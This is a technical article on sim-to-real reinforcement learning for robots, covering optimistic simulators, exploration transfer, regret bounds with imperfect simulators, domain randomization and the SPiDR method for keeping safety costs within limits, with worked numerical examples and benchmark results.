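No route in this simulator leads to the star. We could rule it out by requiring that the best score achievable in the simulator be at least as high as the best score achievable in the real world, but a simulator with a gate in the wrong place would still pass. The agent would try the false gate, hit an obstacle, correct the simulator, and be left with an unbroken wall again. Such a simulator is no better than one made by guessing where the gate is.

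Jiang's condition is therefore stricter. When any subset of the simulator's errors is corrected, the best policy in the resulting simulator must still look at least as good as the best policy in reality. A simulator with the real gate and three false ones meets this condition, because the real gate stays open however many false ones the agent closes. The multi-fidelity method of Cutler and colleagues also relied on optimistic simulators, but it assumed one error margin for all states and actions, whereas Jiang allows large errors as long as there are few of them.

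### Repairing the simulator from real trials

Given an optimistic simulator, Jiang's algorithm works in rounds. It computes the best policy in the current simulator and runs it in the real world to estimate the policy's reward. If the estimate is close to the simulated reward, the algorithm stops and returns that policy. Otherwise it keeps running the policy and records what follows each action. Once it has enough records for some state-action pair, it replaces that pair's simulated transition with the observed frequencies and starts the next round.

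The algorithm makes progress because a disappointing result is informative. If the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the target accuracy is ε, a policy that falls too far short of its prediction must visit uncorrected errors at least ε/10 times per trial on average. Every failed round therefore collects data where the simulator is wrong, and the agent never has to explore the parts that are right. For *n* wrong pairs and a failure probability of δ, the number of real trials is at most of the order

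$$\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^3}\;n\Big(n+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The number of states and actions doesn't appear, so the guarantee is the same for a grid of a hundred cells and one of a billion.

The bound is still far too large to use for planning an experiment. With *H* = 50, ε = 0.1 and one wrong pair, the first factor alone is more than six billion trials. A pair counts as wrong if its error exceeds ε/(10*H*²), which is 4 in a million here. Almost any simulator of a physical robot would exceed that for nearly every pair. Jiang calls the assumption of few errors potentially unrealistic, but shows that it can be relaxed by comparing the expected future reward after an action instead of the exact probabilities. A cube that lands a millimeter off would then count as correct if the arm could pick it up just as well from there.

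Engineers usually can't rewrite single transitions inside a complex simulator, so he also gives a version that doesn't require this. Once the agent finds a wrong pair, this version ends any simulated episode that reaches it. Since no reward follows, the next policy avoids that pair. This takes on the order of *H*² trials instead of *H*⁴, or 2.5 million for the same example. However, the agent also avoids places it could have used. If the simulator wrongly teleports the agent from the gate straight to the star, the repair algorithm learns what really happens beyond the gate, while the agent in the second version never goes through the gate again.

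### When the robot needs the simulator again

Both algorithms return to the simulator after every correction. Jiang proved that a learner can't keep the number of real-world trials independent of the number of states and actions if it collects all its real data without regard to the simulator and only consults the simulator afterwards. This holds even if the simulator satisfies his optimism condition, but it doesn't prove that every learner must return to the simulator.

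Suppose a robot arm has 1,000 possible grips, and two of them work better than the rest in the simulator. A robot that uses the simulator first only has to compare those two in the real world. A robot that collects its data first has to try all 1,000, because it doesn't know which two will matter. The proof is by contradiction. If ignoring the simulator while collecting data worked, the same few datasets could be reused with a different simulator for every pair of grips, and the robot could find the best of all 1,000 with fewer attempts than are known to be necessary.

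People usually train in the simulator first and collect real data second. The theorem covers the opposite order, so it doesn't rule this out. Jiang leaves open whether one or two visits to the simulator are enough. His proof can't settle the question, because a robot could copy the whole simulator into its memory and consult it at any later time.

When training ends before the robot starts work, the number of real-world failures depends on what the robot takes with it. If it keeps the simulator that shows four gates and can replan after each collision, it finds the real gate after at most three failures. A robot that carries only the finished policy can reach only one gate. If that gate is false, the policy contains no information about the other three, and the robot has to search the whole wall. The simulator is therefore still useful after training ends.

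### Transferring policies that explore

A robot can also learn several policies in the simulator, chosen for the data they will collect in the real world. Wagenmaker and colleagues showed that this can work even if the robot never uses the simulator again, and that the more obvious methods can take exponentially long.

One example is a version of the combination lock, a standard hard case for exploration. At each step the agent can wait or leave. Leaving earns about half a point and rules out any further reward. If the agent waits until the end, it earns a full point with probability 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality. Waiting therefore earns 0.25 points on average in the simulator and 0.75 in reality, so the best policy is to leave in the simulator but to wait in reality.

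An agent that chooses evenly at random between the two actions has to choose "wait" 49 times in a row to try the last step of a 50-step trial, which happens less than once in 500 trillion trials. Starting from the simulator's best policy doesn't help, because that policy always leaves, so the agent waits only when it deviates at random. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, direct transfer with random deviations needs on the order of 2^*H* trials to do substantially better than the simulator's error allows. They also proved a lower bound of order 2^(*H*/2) trials for a common way of exploring without a simulator, in which the agent follows its current best guess and sometimes acts at random. With 50 steps, that is about 34 million trials, or 64 years at one a minute.

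However, the simulator is correct about everything before the last step. A policy trained in it to reach as many different situations as possible includes waiting until the end. This behavior transfers perfectly, so the real agent reaches the last step in its first trial with that policy. After 20 trials it will have seen about 15 payoffs on average, compared with the 5 that the simulator predicts, so it soon learns that waiting is better. Reaching the right situation usually takes less precision than solving the task, so a policy trained to explore can still work when an error in the simulator makes the trained solution fail.

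For every step *h* of the trial, their algorithm first trains a set of policies that together produce varied data at that step. In half of its real trials, the robot follows one of these policies up to step *h* and then acts at random until the end. The algorithm fits a value function to the results, working backward from the last step, and derives a new policy from that function. It uses the remaining trials to compare this policy with the simulator's best one and keeps whichever earns more reward. This comparison protects the robot from ending up with a policy much worse than direct transfer would have given it.

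The random actions are needed because exploration that looks complete in the simulator may miss something important in reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an example with four actions, three of which have identical effects in the simulator. An exploration policy can cover every outcome in the simulator while trying only one of those three. If one of the other two is the best action in reality, the robot will never discover this, however long it runs. But when the simulator is accurate enough, a short run of random actions can reach anything the exploration policies missed. The length of that run grows only with the logarithm of the quantities involved, which keeps the total number of trials polynomial.

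### How accurate the simulator has to be

The guarantee applies to low-rank MDPs, in which *d* numerical features of a state and action determine the probabilities of everything that can follow. The functions that the algorithm fits must be able to represent the exact result of each one-step value calculation, both in the simulator and in reality. Write *A* for the number of actions and λ for the coverage, which describes how well the best exploration policies reach the hardest direction of the feature space in the simulator. The theorem then requires

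$$e\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H\,A^3},\qquad T\ \ge\ c\,\frac{d^2H^{16}}{\varepsilon^8}\,\log\frac{H|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

where *T* is the number of real trials, ε the accepted loss of reward, δ the probability of failure, |*F*| the number of candidate functions and *c* a constant.

Suppose *d* = 10, *H* = 50 and there are four actions. Coverage can't exceed 1/*d*, or 0.1. The denominator is 64 × 10 × 50 × 64 = 2,048,000, so even at that maximum, *e* has to be below about 5 in 100 million, which an engineer could hardly verify, let alone achieve.

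At that accuracy, by the simulation lemma, the simulator's best policy loses at most 2 × 50² × 0.00000005 = 0.00025 points out of 50 when transferred directly. So in this example the theorem only applies where direct transfer is already almost perfect, and exploring is only proven to recover the last few ten-thousandths of a point. In general, combining the two formulas shows that direct transfer loses at most 1/(32*d*²*A*³) of the maximum reward wherever the theorem's condition holds.

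The number of trials is equally impractical. Even if the laboratory accepts a loss of one point in 50, *d*²*H*¹⁶/ε⁸ comes to more than 10²⁹. That is larger than 2⁵⁰, the exponential figure that the method is supposed to improve on, because *H*¹⁶ is smaller than 2^*H* only for trials longer than about 110 steps. This is an upper bound, so the method may need fewer trials. "Exponential improvement" describes how the numbers grow with the length of the task, so it is little help in estimating how many trials a particular robot needs. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their accuracy condition is necessary, and their experiments suggest that the idea works with simulators much less accurate than the condition requires.

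### Tests of exploration transfer

The practical version trains a group of policies in the simulator, along with a network that learns to identify the acting policy from the robot's state. Each policy receives the task reward plus a bonus for being identifiable, so the policies learn different behaviors. When training in the simulator for the physical-robot test, a policy received the bonus only if it already did reasonably well at the task, which kept exploration near useful behavior. The real robot runs these policies and adds their data to the replay buffer of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, which learns the final policy.

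The only test on real hardware used a Franka Emika Panda, the same model as the cube-grasping arm, which had to push a puck from the middle of a table to its edge. Policies trained for the task in the simulator failed on the real arm, even with domain randomization (training across many simulated versions with different friction). Wagenmaker and colleagues then compared fine-tuning the simulator-trained policy on data it collected itself with a method that began with 15 exploration policies. Simulator training took about three hours on one consumer GPU, and real training took about 90 minutes. The method with exploration policies solved the task in 6 of 6 runs, while fine-tuning the simulator-trained policy on its own data solved it in 0 of 6. Learning from scratch on the real arm did worse than both.

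If the two methods were equally good and six of the twelve runs succeeded by chance, all six successes would fall under the same method about once in 460 cases. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, although it comes from one task on one arm. The exploration policies pushed the puck more often, while the fine-tuned policy settled on a poor solution and rarely collected data that would have shown a better one.

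The other tests used a modified simulator in place of the real world. In one, an arm with a chopstick had to touch a hanging ball, and this simulator had twice the control frequency and different movement limits. The only reward was for touching the ball. The directly transferred policy never touched it, so the learner had nothing to learn from. The exploration policies touched it occasionally, and the learner then solved the task. But most of the saved exploration policies earned no reward, and the researchers needed an initial round of trials to find the useful ones. Policies trained for variety alone did clearly worse than those trained for both variety and the task.

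In a hammering task, the nail's position and stiffness were far outside the range seen in training. Direct transfer still learned something, but more slowly and with a much lower final success rate. Direct transfer can therefore still learn when the simulator is wrong, but it fails completely if the transferred policy never comes near the reward.

### Bounds on regret with an imperfect simulator

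The results so far concern the quality of the final policy. Newer work also bounds cumulative regret, which includes the reward lost during training. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that, in the worst case, data from a system with different dynamics can't reduce the number of real samples needed. It can if the differences are "separable", meaning that each simulated transition is either exactly right or wrong by at least a known amount.

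Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, object that real differences seldom fit such an assumption. They allow errors of any size but require a known upper limit ν on the error for each state-action pair, measured as twice the total variation distance. For every action, the algorithm computes one optimistic estimate of its value from real data alone and another from real and simulated data together, with an allowance for the simulator's error. It uses the smaller estimate because both are upper limits on the true value, so the smaller one is closer to it. If the simulated data are poor, the algorithm relies on the real data.

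Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term for limited simulated data, the regret over *K* trials with *S* states and *A* actions is at most

$$H\min\big\{\sqrt{SAK},\;K\tilde\nu\big\},\qquad \tilde\nu=\max\{H^2\nu,\;H^3\nu^2\}$$

with ν now the largest limit for any pair. The first term is the usual regret of learning without a simulator. The second is smaller early on and grows faster, so a simulator helps most at the beginning.

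Suppose trials have 50 steps, there are 4,000 state-action pairs, and *e* = 0.0001, so that ν = 0.0002. Over 10,000 trials, the regret bound without a simulator is about 32 points per trial out of a possible 50. With the simulator, it falls to 25. But a laboratory that can run its simulator without limit could simply use the simulator's best policy, and the simulation lemma bounds the resulting loss at 0.5 points per trial, which is 50 times lower. Learning from real data alone would take about 40 million trials to guarantee lower total regret than this.

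Wu and colleagues also prove that with plentiful simulated data and few real trials, any algorithm must lose at least on the order of *H*²ν per trial in the worst case. This lower bound has the same form as the simulation lemma, so the *H*² in that lemma isn't only an artifact of a crude proof. Unlike a fixed policy, which loses the same amount in every trial, their algorithm can keep learning from real data.

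They argue that some advance knowledge of the simulator's error is necessary. Earlier work on bandits showed that, without such knowledge, no algorithm that uses biased data is guaranteed to beat one that ignores the data. Laboratories rarely have a reliable figure for the largest error in their simulator, so these bounds are hard to apply even where they look favorable.

The real system can also change after the simulator is calibrated. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a fleet of units that follow the simulator's best policy while the system drifts. If the change affects an action that the policy never takes, recalibrating from the fleet's own data doesn't help, and the regret grows with the square of the operating time. As an invented example, suppose an arm makes 100 grasps a day from above, and wear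 on its fingers increases the success-rate advantage of an untried side grip by 0.1 percentage points each day. The arm loses 0.1 successful grasps on the first day and 10 on the hundredth, for a total of about 500. After 200 days the total is about 2,000.

Only trying the side grip would reveal the change, but if nothing has changed and the side grip is worse, each attempt lowers performance. Parikh and colleagues prove that no method can detect hidden changes without some loss of performance. They compared strategies in a simulation of vending machines, where a bad action is ordering stock that doesn't sell. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the simulator's original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, random experiments on a sample of the machines did best in most scenarios.

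### Fewer trials can still do damage

These bounds cover real trials and lost reward, but not physical damage such as a broken gripper. The methods save trials by sending the robot to places where damage may be more likely.

Jiang's algorithm always runs the policy that looks best in an optimistic simulator. If the simulator shows a gate where there is really a wall, the robot drives into the wall. It then has to collect a set number of records there before it corrects the error. For *H* = 50 and ε = 0.1, guaranteeing accuracy takes on the order of 250,000 records, even in the version that leaves the simulator unchanged. An engineer would stop after the first collision, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover stopping that early.

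Safety and sample efficiency therefore benefit from opposite kinds of simulator error. A simulator that shows too many walls keeps the robot away from danger but may also keep it from the reward. If the simulator instead shows too many gates, the robot reaches the reward but has collisions along the way.

Exploration transfer takes risks more directly. In the version with the guarantee, half of the real trials are exploratory, and on average the robot acts at random for about half of each. So around a quarter of all its steps are random, with no check on whether they are safe. This is acceptable for an arm that pushes a light puck around a table but not for an arm next to a person, and the theorem's assumptions do not distinguish between the two. The condition in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* has a similar problem. As Wu and colleagues point out, the robot must be able to reach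 every region where the simulator is wrong, which may be impossible under safety limits.

Parikh and colleagues limit exploration by having the operator set a budget for the loss from trying actions that the current policy doesn't recommend, and by confining the trials to a sample of units for a fixed period. Without a budget, losses can end in bankruptcy, from which the operator can't recover. But the budget uses losses computed in the recalibrated simulator, and the proof that the budget limits real losses assumes that the system hasn't changed. If the simulator shows a dangerous grip as harmless, trying that grip uses none of the budget. Algorithms such as SOOPER, which combines a regret bound with a safety constraint, treat harm separately from regret.

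## How can a policy trained only in simulation act well and safely on first use?

Zero-shot transfer means using a simulator-trained policy on the real robot with no further training there. The reality gap therefore affects the robot's first trial, before anyone has seen how it fails. Engineers prepare by measuring the real robot, training the policy in many different simulators, having it estimate the current physics from what has just happened, and correcting the simulator with recorded real motion. They often combine several of these methods.

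### Measuring the real robot

System identification means finding the real system's parameters, such as masses, friction and motor strength, and entering them in the simulator. An engineer can simply weigh a part. For quantities that are harder to measure, the robot performs some motions and a program replays the same commands in simulation, adjusting the parameters ξ until the simulated motion matches the recorded one:

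$$\hat\xi=\arg\min_{\xi}\sum_t\big\|s^{\text{real}}_{t+1}-f_\xi(s_t,a_t)\big\|^2$$

Here *f*_ξ is the state the simulator predicts after action *a_t* in state *s_t*. Xue and colleagues calibrated their humanoid's fingers similarly.

A simulator can match the recording and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose the recording shows how fast a gripper accelerates along a rail. A one-kilogram gripper produces the same recording as a two-kilogram gripper with a motor twice as strong. The two grippers accelerate differently only when they pick up something, such as a half-kilogram cube, which cuts the lighter one's acceleration by a third and the heavier one's by a fifth. A simulator with the wrong mass and motor strength would therefore look accurate until the robot started its task.

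### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomization deals with parameters that nobody has measured well. The engineer sets a range for friction, for example, and draws a value from it for each training episode instead of using a single best guess. Other physical and visual properties are varied in the same way. The policy learns to earn a high average reward across the resulting simulators. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the random variations around it are likely to include the real system.

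Chen and colleagues cite two early successes. In 2016, researchers trained a camera-guided quadrotor using only rendered scenes. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects with its fingers, randomizing both physical properties, such as friction, and the objects' appearance.

Randomization helps only if it covers what the simulator gets wrong. To train the cube-grasping arm, As and colleagues varied the lighting, camera position, surface appearance and image brightness. Failures on the real arm still came mainly from differences between rendered and real images, despite this randomization, and from the contact between gripper and cube, which isn't among the randomized properties they list.

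A single observation leaves many properties hidden. For example, a camera image doesn't show how slippery a cube is, but the cube's movement after the first touch does. Engineers therefore often give the policy a memory, usually a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The policy can then grip harder after a cube has slipped. This isn't further training, because the network's weights stay fixed on the real robot and only the stored information changes.

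### What memory is worth

Suppose a trial consists of 250 attempts to lift the same cube, which is returned to the same spot after each attempt. In half of the simulators only the top grip works, and in the other half only the side grip works. A policy that uses only the current image can't distinguish the two kinds of simulator, so an average of 125 attempts fail, whichever grip it uses. A policy with memory tries one grip and switches if that grip fails, so at most one attempt fails.

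Chen and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They assume that there are *M* simulators, that one of them matches the real system exactly, and that training finds the policy with the highest average reward among all policies with memory. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most *D* steps on average. Over a trial of *H* steps, each worth at most one point, the real reward then falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

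$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

The available reward grows in proportion to *H*, but the loss grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so the loss per step shrinks as trials get longer. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of *H*, because a policy can find out early which system it is in and act optimally from then on. For a policy without memory, the loss per step may not shrink at all in the worst case.

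For the central step of the proof, suppose some policy loses at most *C* points in each of the *M* simulators, for example by testing the physics first and then acting accordingly. Its losses total at most *MC*. The policy from domain randomization has the best average across the simulators, so its losses can't total more than that. Even if all of them fell on the one simulator that matches reality, the real robot would lose at most *MC*.

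The bound is of little use for short tasks. With ten simulators and *D* = 10, ignoring constants, it exceeds the total available reward until a trial lasts about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 steps a second. Real policies adapt much sooner, so the theorem explains why memory helps but can't be used to predict how well a particular robot will do.

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes the worst mistakes, which are those it can't undo. Moldovan and Abbeel criticized the same assumption in the theory of exploration. Chen and colleagues show that without it, domain randomization can lose an amount proportional to *H*, which is as bad as any policy can do. A policy that has to try a grip to learn which system it is in may break the gripper before it can use what it learned.

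### Correcting the simulator with recorded motion

The theorem holds only if the simulator matches reality, and recordings from the real robot can help engineers get closer to that match. A method called Grounded Action Transformation changes the commands sent to the simulator and leaves its physics alone. A program learns from the recordings how the real robot responds to each command. It also learns which command produces a given movement in the simulator. Whenever the policy chooses an action during training, the program predicts the real robot's movement and sends the simulator the command that reproduces it. If the real arm moves 8 millimeters on a command of 10, and the simulated arm moves the full 10, the program sends the simulator a command of 8. The policy learns to compensate by issuing a command of 12.5 millimeters when it needs to move the arm 10.

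SimOpt uses data from the real robot to adjust the simulator's randomization. Engineers train a policy across a range of simulator parameters, run it on the real robot and in simulation, and shift the range toward parameters that reproduce the real motion. They repeat this for several rounds and limit how far the range can move in each. Every round runs an unfinished policy on the real robot, where any mistakes have physical consequences.

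*DROPO* (2022) needs real data only once, before training starts. The data don't have to come from the policy that will eventually run, so an operator could steer the robot carefully while recording. For each recorded moment, a program draws many sets of parameters from a distribution *p*_φ, puts a simulator with each set into the recorded state, applies the recorded action and looks at the spread of the predicted next states. (It can also apply several actions in a row before comparing.) It then adjusts the distribution so that the recorded next states become as likely as possible:

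$$\phi^{\star}=\arg\max_{\phi}\sum_t\log p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Finally, the policy trains in simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. Fitting a distribution instead of a single value keeps some variation where no one setting explains all the recordings.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, methods of this kind settle on the best fit the simulator allows, given enough data. One assumption is identifiability, which means that different parameters must produce different data. The gripper on the rail doesn't satisfy this assumption. Even the best fit can be wrong if the simulator has no parameter for the effect that matters.

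### Equal scores in simulation, unequal robots

A high score in simulation doesn't show that any of this preparation has worked. For the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands, As and colleagues trained one set of policies with 128 randomized simulators and another with 8,192. In simulation, the two sets scored about the same. On the real robot, a policy trained with 128 simulators was less stable and earned much less reward, while one trained with 8,192 transferred well with no further training.

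A likely reason is that 128 simulators miss most of the possible combinations of parameters. Suppose the engineers vary ten parameters and count each only as high or low. That gives 1,024 combinations, so 128 simulators miss at least seven-eighths of them, while 8,192 provide eight for each on average. A policy can do well in all 128 by relying on accidental features of those particular simulators. The comparison covers only two settings on one robot, and the number of parallel simulators also changes how much data arrives between training updates, so variety may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison does mean that engineers can't safely choose between policies by their simulated scores.

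Variety in the task also seems to matter. In their main experiments, As and colleagues trained the Go1 on a third of the usual range of forward speeds. The resulting policy was less robust on the real robot, even though they used the same reduced range there.

### How often zero-shot transfer succeeds now

Xue and colleagues' humanoid, which succeeded in 54 of 59 trials, is still one of the strongest recent results. For grasping, *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026) used RL to train a policy in simulation and tested it on three real robot hands, with ten objects in five poses each. The success rates over 50 grasps per hand were 88%, 86% and 72%. Success also varied by object. For example, two of the hands picked up a toy dog in all five attempts, while the third did so in only two.

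*DexSim2Real* (2026), which uses a large pretrained model to choose what to randomize, reports an average success rate of 78.2% over six real manipulation tasks. *RESET* (2026) refines robot programs in simulation with the help of a language model, so it isn't RL, but it faces the same reality gap. Its programs, transferred from simulation unchanged, succeeded in 223 of 280 real trials on four robots. Both papers also report success rates in simulation.

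| Robot or method | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| *RESET*, two-armed Franka (80 trials) | 96% | 95% |
| *RESET*, xTrainer arms (80 trials) | 97% | 91% |
| *RESET*, ARX LIFT2 arms (80 trials) | 80% | 76% |
| *RESET*, Unitree G1 humanoid (40 trials) | 84% | 33% |
| Pick and place, ordinary randomization | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Pick and place, *DexSim2Real* | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Stacking, ordinary randomization | 88.5% | 58.3% |
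| Stacking, *DexSim2Real* | 93.1% | 85.7% |

In the pick-and-place task, the two methods differ by less than 4 points in simulation but by more than 20 in reality, much like the two sets of Go1 policies. *DexSim2Real* says that its lead over one rival method is largest on contact-heavy tasks, but one of its two examples is a 9.4-point lead, below the 13.1-point average, so its comparison needs some care.

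*RESET* also tested whether its simulator predicts individual outcomes, by recreating each real scene in simulation and running the same program there. The simulated and real outcomes agreed in 95% of trials on the xTrainer arms, but those arms succeeded in 91% of real trials, so a simulator that always predicted success would have agreed almost as often. On the LIFT2 arms, the outcomes agreed in 90% of trials and the real success rate was 76%, which is better evidence that the simulator can predict failures.

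Zero-shot transfer can still fail badly. In *AffordSim* (2026), five policies trained only on simulated data attempted four tasks on a real Franka arm, ten times each. The best succeeded in 25% of trials, and a simple policy that copied simulated demonstrations never succeeded. These success rates don't measure how much harm the failures did.

### Why a safe average can hide an unsafe robot

To limit harm, engineers can combine domain randomization with a CMDP. The policy then maximizes its average reward over the simulators while keeping its average cost below the limit *d*:

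$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d$$

Suppose a policy's cost is zero in nine simulators and 20 in a tenth, which has a slippery floor. The average cost is 2, which is within a limit of 5, but if the real floor is slippery, the policy's cost will be 20.

The average cost across simulators can also be too low because every simulator is wrong in the same direction. *SPiDR* (Qu et al., 2025) constructs an example in which a robot makes a single choice between a bold and a careful action. Either action can lead to a risky place, where every later step brings one point of reward and one point of cost, or to a harmless place, where nothing happens. The bold action leads to the risky place 55% of the time in every simulator but 60% of the time in reality. For the careful action, the figures are 50% and 55%. (Other percentages would also fit the construction.) With a discount factor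 of 0.99, ending up in the risky place has a total cost of 99 points. The limit on expected cost is 54.45, so the bold action just meets it in the simulators but exceeds it in reality, where its expected cost is 59.4.

| Action | Cost in simulation | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 54.45 | 59.40 |
| Careful | 49.50 | 54.45 |

Both actions stay within the limit in simulation, and the bold one earns more reward, so a policy trained with domain randomization takes it. In reality, only the careful action stays within the limit. More simulators wouldn't help, because they are all identical.

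### A penalty for uncertain physics

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", starts from an upper bound on the real cost:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]+L_C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[W_{\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

The first term is the average cost in simulation. In the second, *W*_ξ(π) measures how wrong simulator ξ is about the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy encounters there, with more weight on those it encounters often or early. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn the simulated prediction into the real one. Unlike the total variation distance in the simulation lemma, this distance stays small when a simulator misplaces the cube by only a millimeter. *L_C* is the most that the future cost can change per unit change in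 the state.

In the example with the bold and careful actions, the bound is exact. The decision accounts for 1% of the discounted time, and the distance between simulation and reality is 0.05 there and zero everywhere else. *L_C* is 100 because the risky and harmless places are one unit apart and differ by 100 points in future cost. The second term is therefore 0.01 × (0.99 × 100 / 0.01) × 0.05 = 4.95, which equals the cost missing from the simulators. Adding it to each action's simulated cost gives 59.40 for the bold action, which is over the limit, and 54.45 for the careful one, which is just within it.

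If the robot's designers could calculate this distance for every state and action, they could add a matching penalty to the cost during training. A proof by As, Qu and colleagues shows that any policy that stays within the cost limit with this penalty included also stays within it on the real robot. The proof uses the largest distance between reality and any of the simulators, so the penalty is usually stricter than necessary.

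The designers can't calculate the distance, because it depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators. At each step, *n* simulators with different parameters start from the same state and action, and the training program measures how far apart their next states are:

$$\upsilon(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,\upsilon(s,a)$$

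The sum runs over the components of the state, such as each position and speed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ = 45 and three simulators predict that a braking car will be at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 meters. The variance is about 0.027, so the penalty for that step is 1.2 points. If they predict 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21 meters, the penalty is only 0.003 points.

Training otherwise works like ordinary domain randomization. The program draws a batch of simulators to run the policy in and, for each one, *n* more for comparison. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the comparison simulators each predict the next state, and the program adds the penalty to the cost. The episode then continues from the next state in the simulator running the policy. Any standard CMDP algorithm can train on this data.

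The extra simulation adds little to the training time. In three tests that varied the number of comparison simulators, *n*, eight were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and 32 made training only slightly longer. On a task with camera images, a million training steps took about 33 minutes with the penalty and 30 without.

### Results on benchmarks and two real robots

As, Qu and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks, including walking, running and steering a car around obstacles. A second simulator, with physics not used in training, stood in for the real world. SPiDR kept the cost within the limit on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded it on every task. RAMU, an earlier method that combines robustness with safety, performed about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks. On the car task, where the training simulator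 left out the forces between tires and ground, only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

They then tested each policy five times on a real remote-controlled car. The car had to reach a goal, and it incurred a cost for leaving the arena or hitting an obstacle, with a higher cost for faster collisions. The policy trained with domain randomization kept the cost within the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's policy stayed within the limit on the real car. It also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly and so didn't overshoot the goal.

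Each policy controlled a real Unitree Go1 robot in ten trials, following speed commands. Every time step with a joint in the outer quarter of its range counted as a cost, since extreme joint positions can make the legs collide. Again SPiDR stayed within the limit, while domain randomization did so only in simulation. Both lost a similar amount of reward on the real robot, so SPiDR's extra caution had no visible effect on how well the robot walked. The results were similar when PPO, another standard training algorithm, replaced SAC.

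SPiDR completed all of its Go1 trials without a fall, while RAMU completed only about 12%. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. SPiDR notes that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

A simpler way to be cautious is to set a stricter limit in simulation than the robot has to meet in reality. On the real car, this reduced the cost but didn't bring it within the limit, even with a simulated limit of zero, which the training algorithm couldn't find a policy to meet. A stricter limit also demands the same caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate. In a simulated version of the car task, randomizing throttle strength over a range four times as wide still produced unsafe policies.

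### When all the simulators share an error

Disagreement among simulators is a poor way to detect errors they all share. If none of them includes an oil patch on the floor, they all predict that the car will brake normally there, so the penalty for disagreement stays small even though the spot is dangerous.

The theory behind SPiDR allows for this only in part. As, Qu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest distance between the real system and any of the simulators is at most

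$$C_1\,\upsilon(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}$$

where ε limits how far the real dynamics can be from the average simulator. Using more simulators reduces the last two terms but not *C*₂ε, which stands for whatever the whole group gets wrong. The proof also assumes that the simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread, which excludes the case where they all predict the same outcome with certainty. As, Qu and colleagues consider this mild, because real robots have noisy sensors and motors. But noise creates spread without revealing a shared error.

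In their own example, the simulators are identical, so the spread in predictions comes entirely from chance. It is 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the careful one, so the penalty is slightly larger for the careful action. Only λ = 19.8 gives the right result. The careful action's penalty is then 19.8 × 0.25 = 4.95, so that action just meets the limit, and the bold action exceeds it. With a smaller λ, the best policy sometimes takes the bold action and breaks the real limit, and with a larger one, no policy meets the limit. If the real probabilities were different, the right λ would be different too, and no one could work it out from the simulators.

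The benchmark results are more encouraging than this example. In most of the six tasks, all the training simulators had the same wrong value for at least one property. In the running task, for example, ground friction was fixed during training and often much lower in the test, yet SPiDR stayed within the limit. One explanation is that the simulators disagree most where small differences have large effects. In a task where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, they disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright and the cart pushed hard. In that position, almost any error in the physics can tip the pole over, including one that all the simulators share. The penalty therefore protects the robot from a shared error if that error matters in the same places as the parameters the engineers vary, which isn't the case for an oil patch on an otherwise flat floor.

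The result then depends on λ, which As, Qu and colleagues set partly by testing on the real robots. They first estimate the typical disagreement in simulation and choose a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. They start on the real robot with the largest value and lower it until the real cost comes close to the limit. On the car they tested four values from 45 to 65, and at 45 the car stayed within the limit and still reached the goal. The first run is safe if the initial λ is large enough, but they must judge this from how accurate they think the simulator is, before they have any evidence from the robot. The performance they report also reflects what they learned from the later runs.

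SPiDR limits expected cost, and any such limit still allows rare, expensive breakages. Five or ten trials are enough to detect a policy that regularly exceeds its limit but not one that destroys a gripper once in a thousand runs.

### The price of caution

A policy that has to work in very different simulators may not be the best one for any of them. Chen and colleagues give a version of their upper bound on the loss for parameters that can take any value in a range. Its main term is divided by the probability that a randomly drawn simulator is close to reality. Doubling the range of each of five parameters makes that probability 32 times smaller and the main term 32 times larger. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, and a policy with memory can avoid much of it by adapting, but engineers still have a reason to limit how far they widen the ranges.

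SPiDR's penalty may similarly keep the robot away from places that are safe and rewarding in reality, only because the simulators' predictions differ there. In one simulated balancing task, a single value of λ kept the cost within the limit for every range of motor strengths, but it reduced the reward somewhat.

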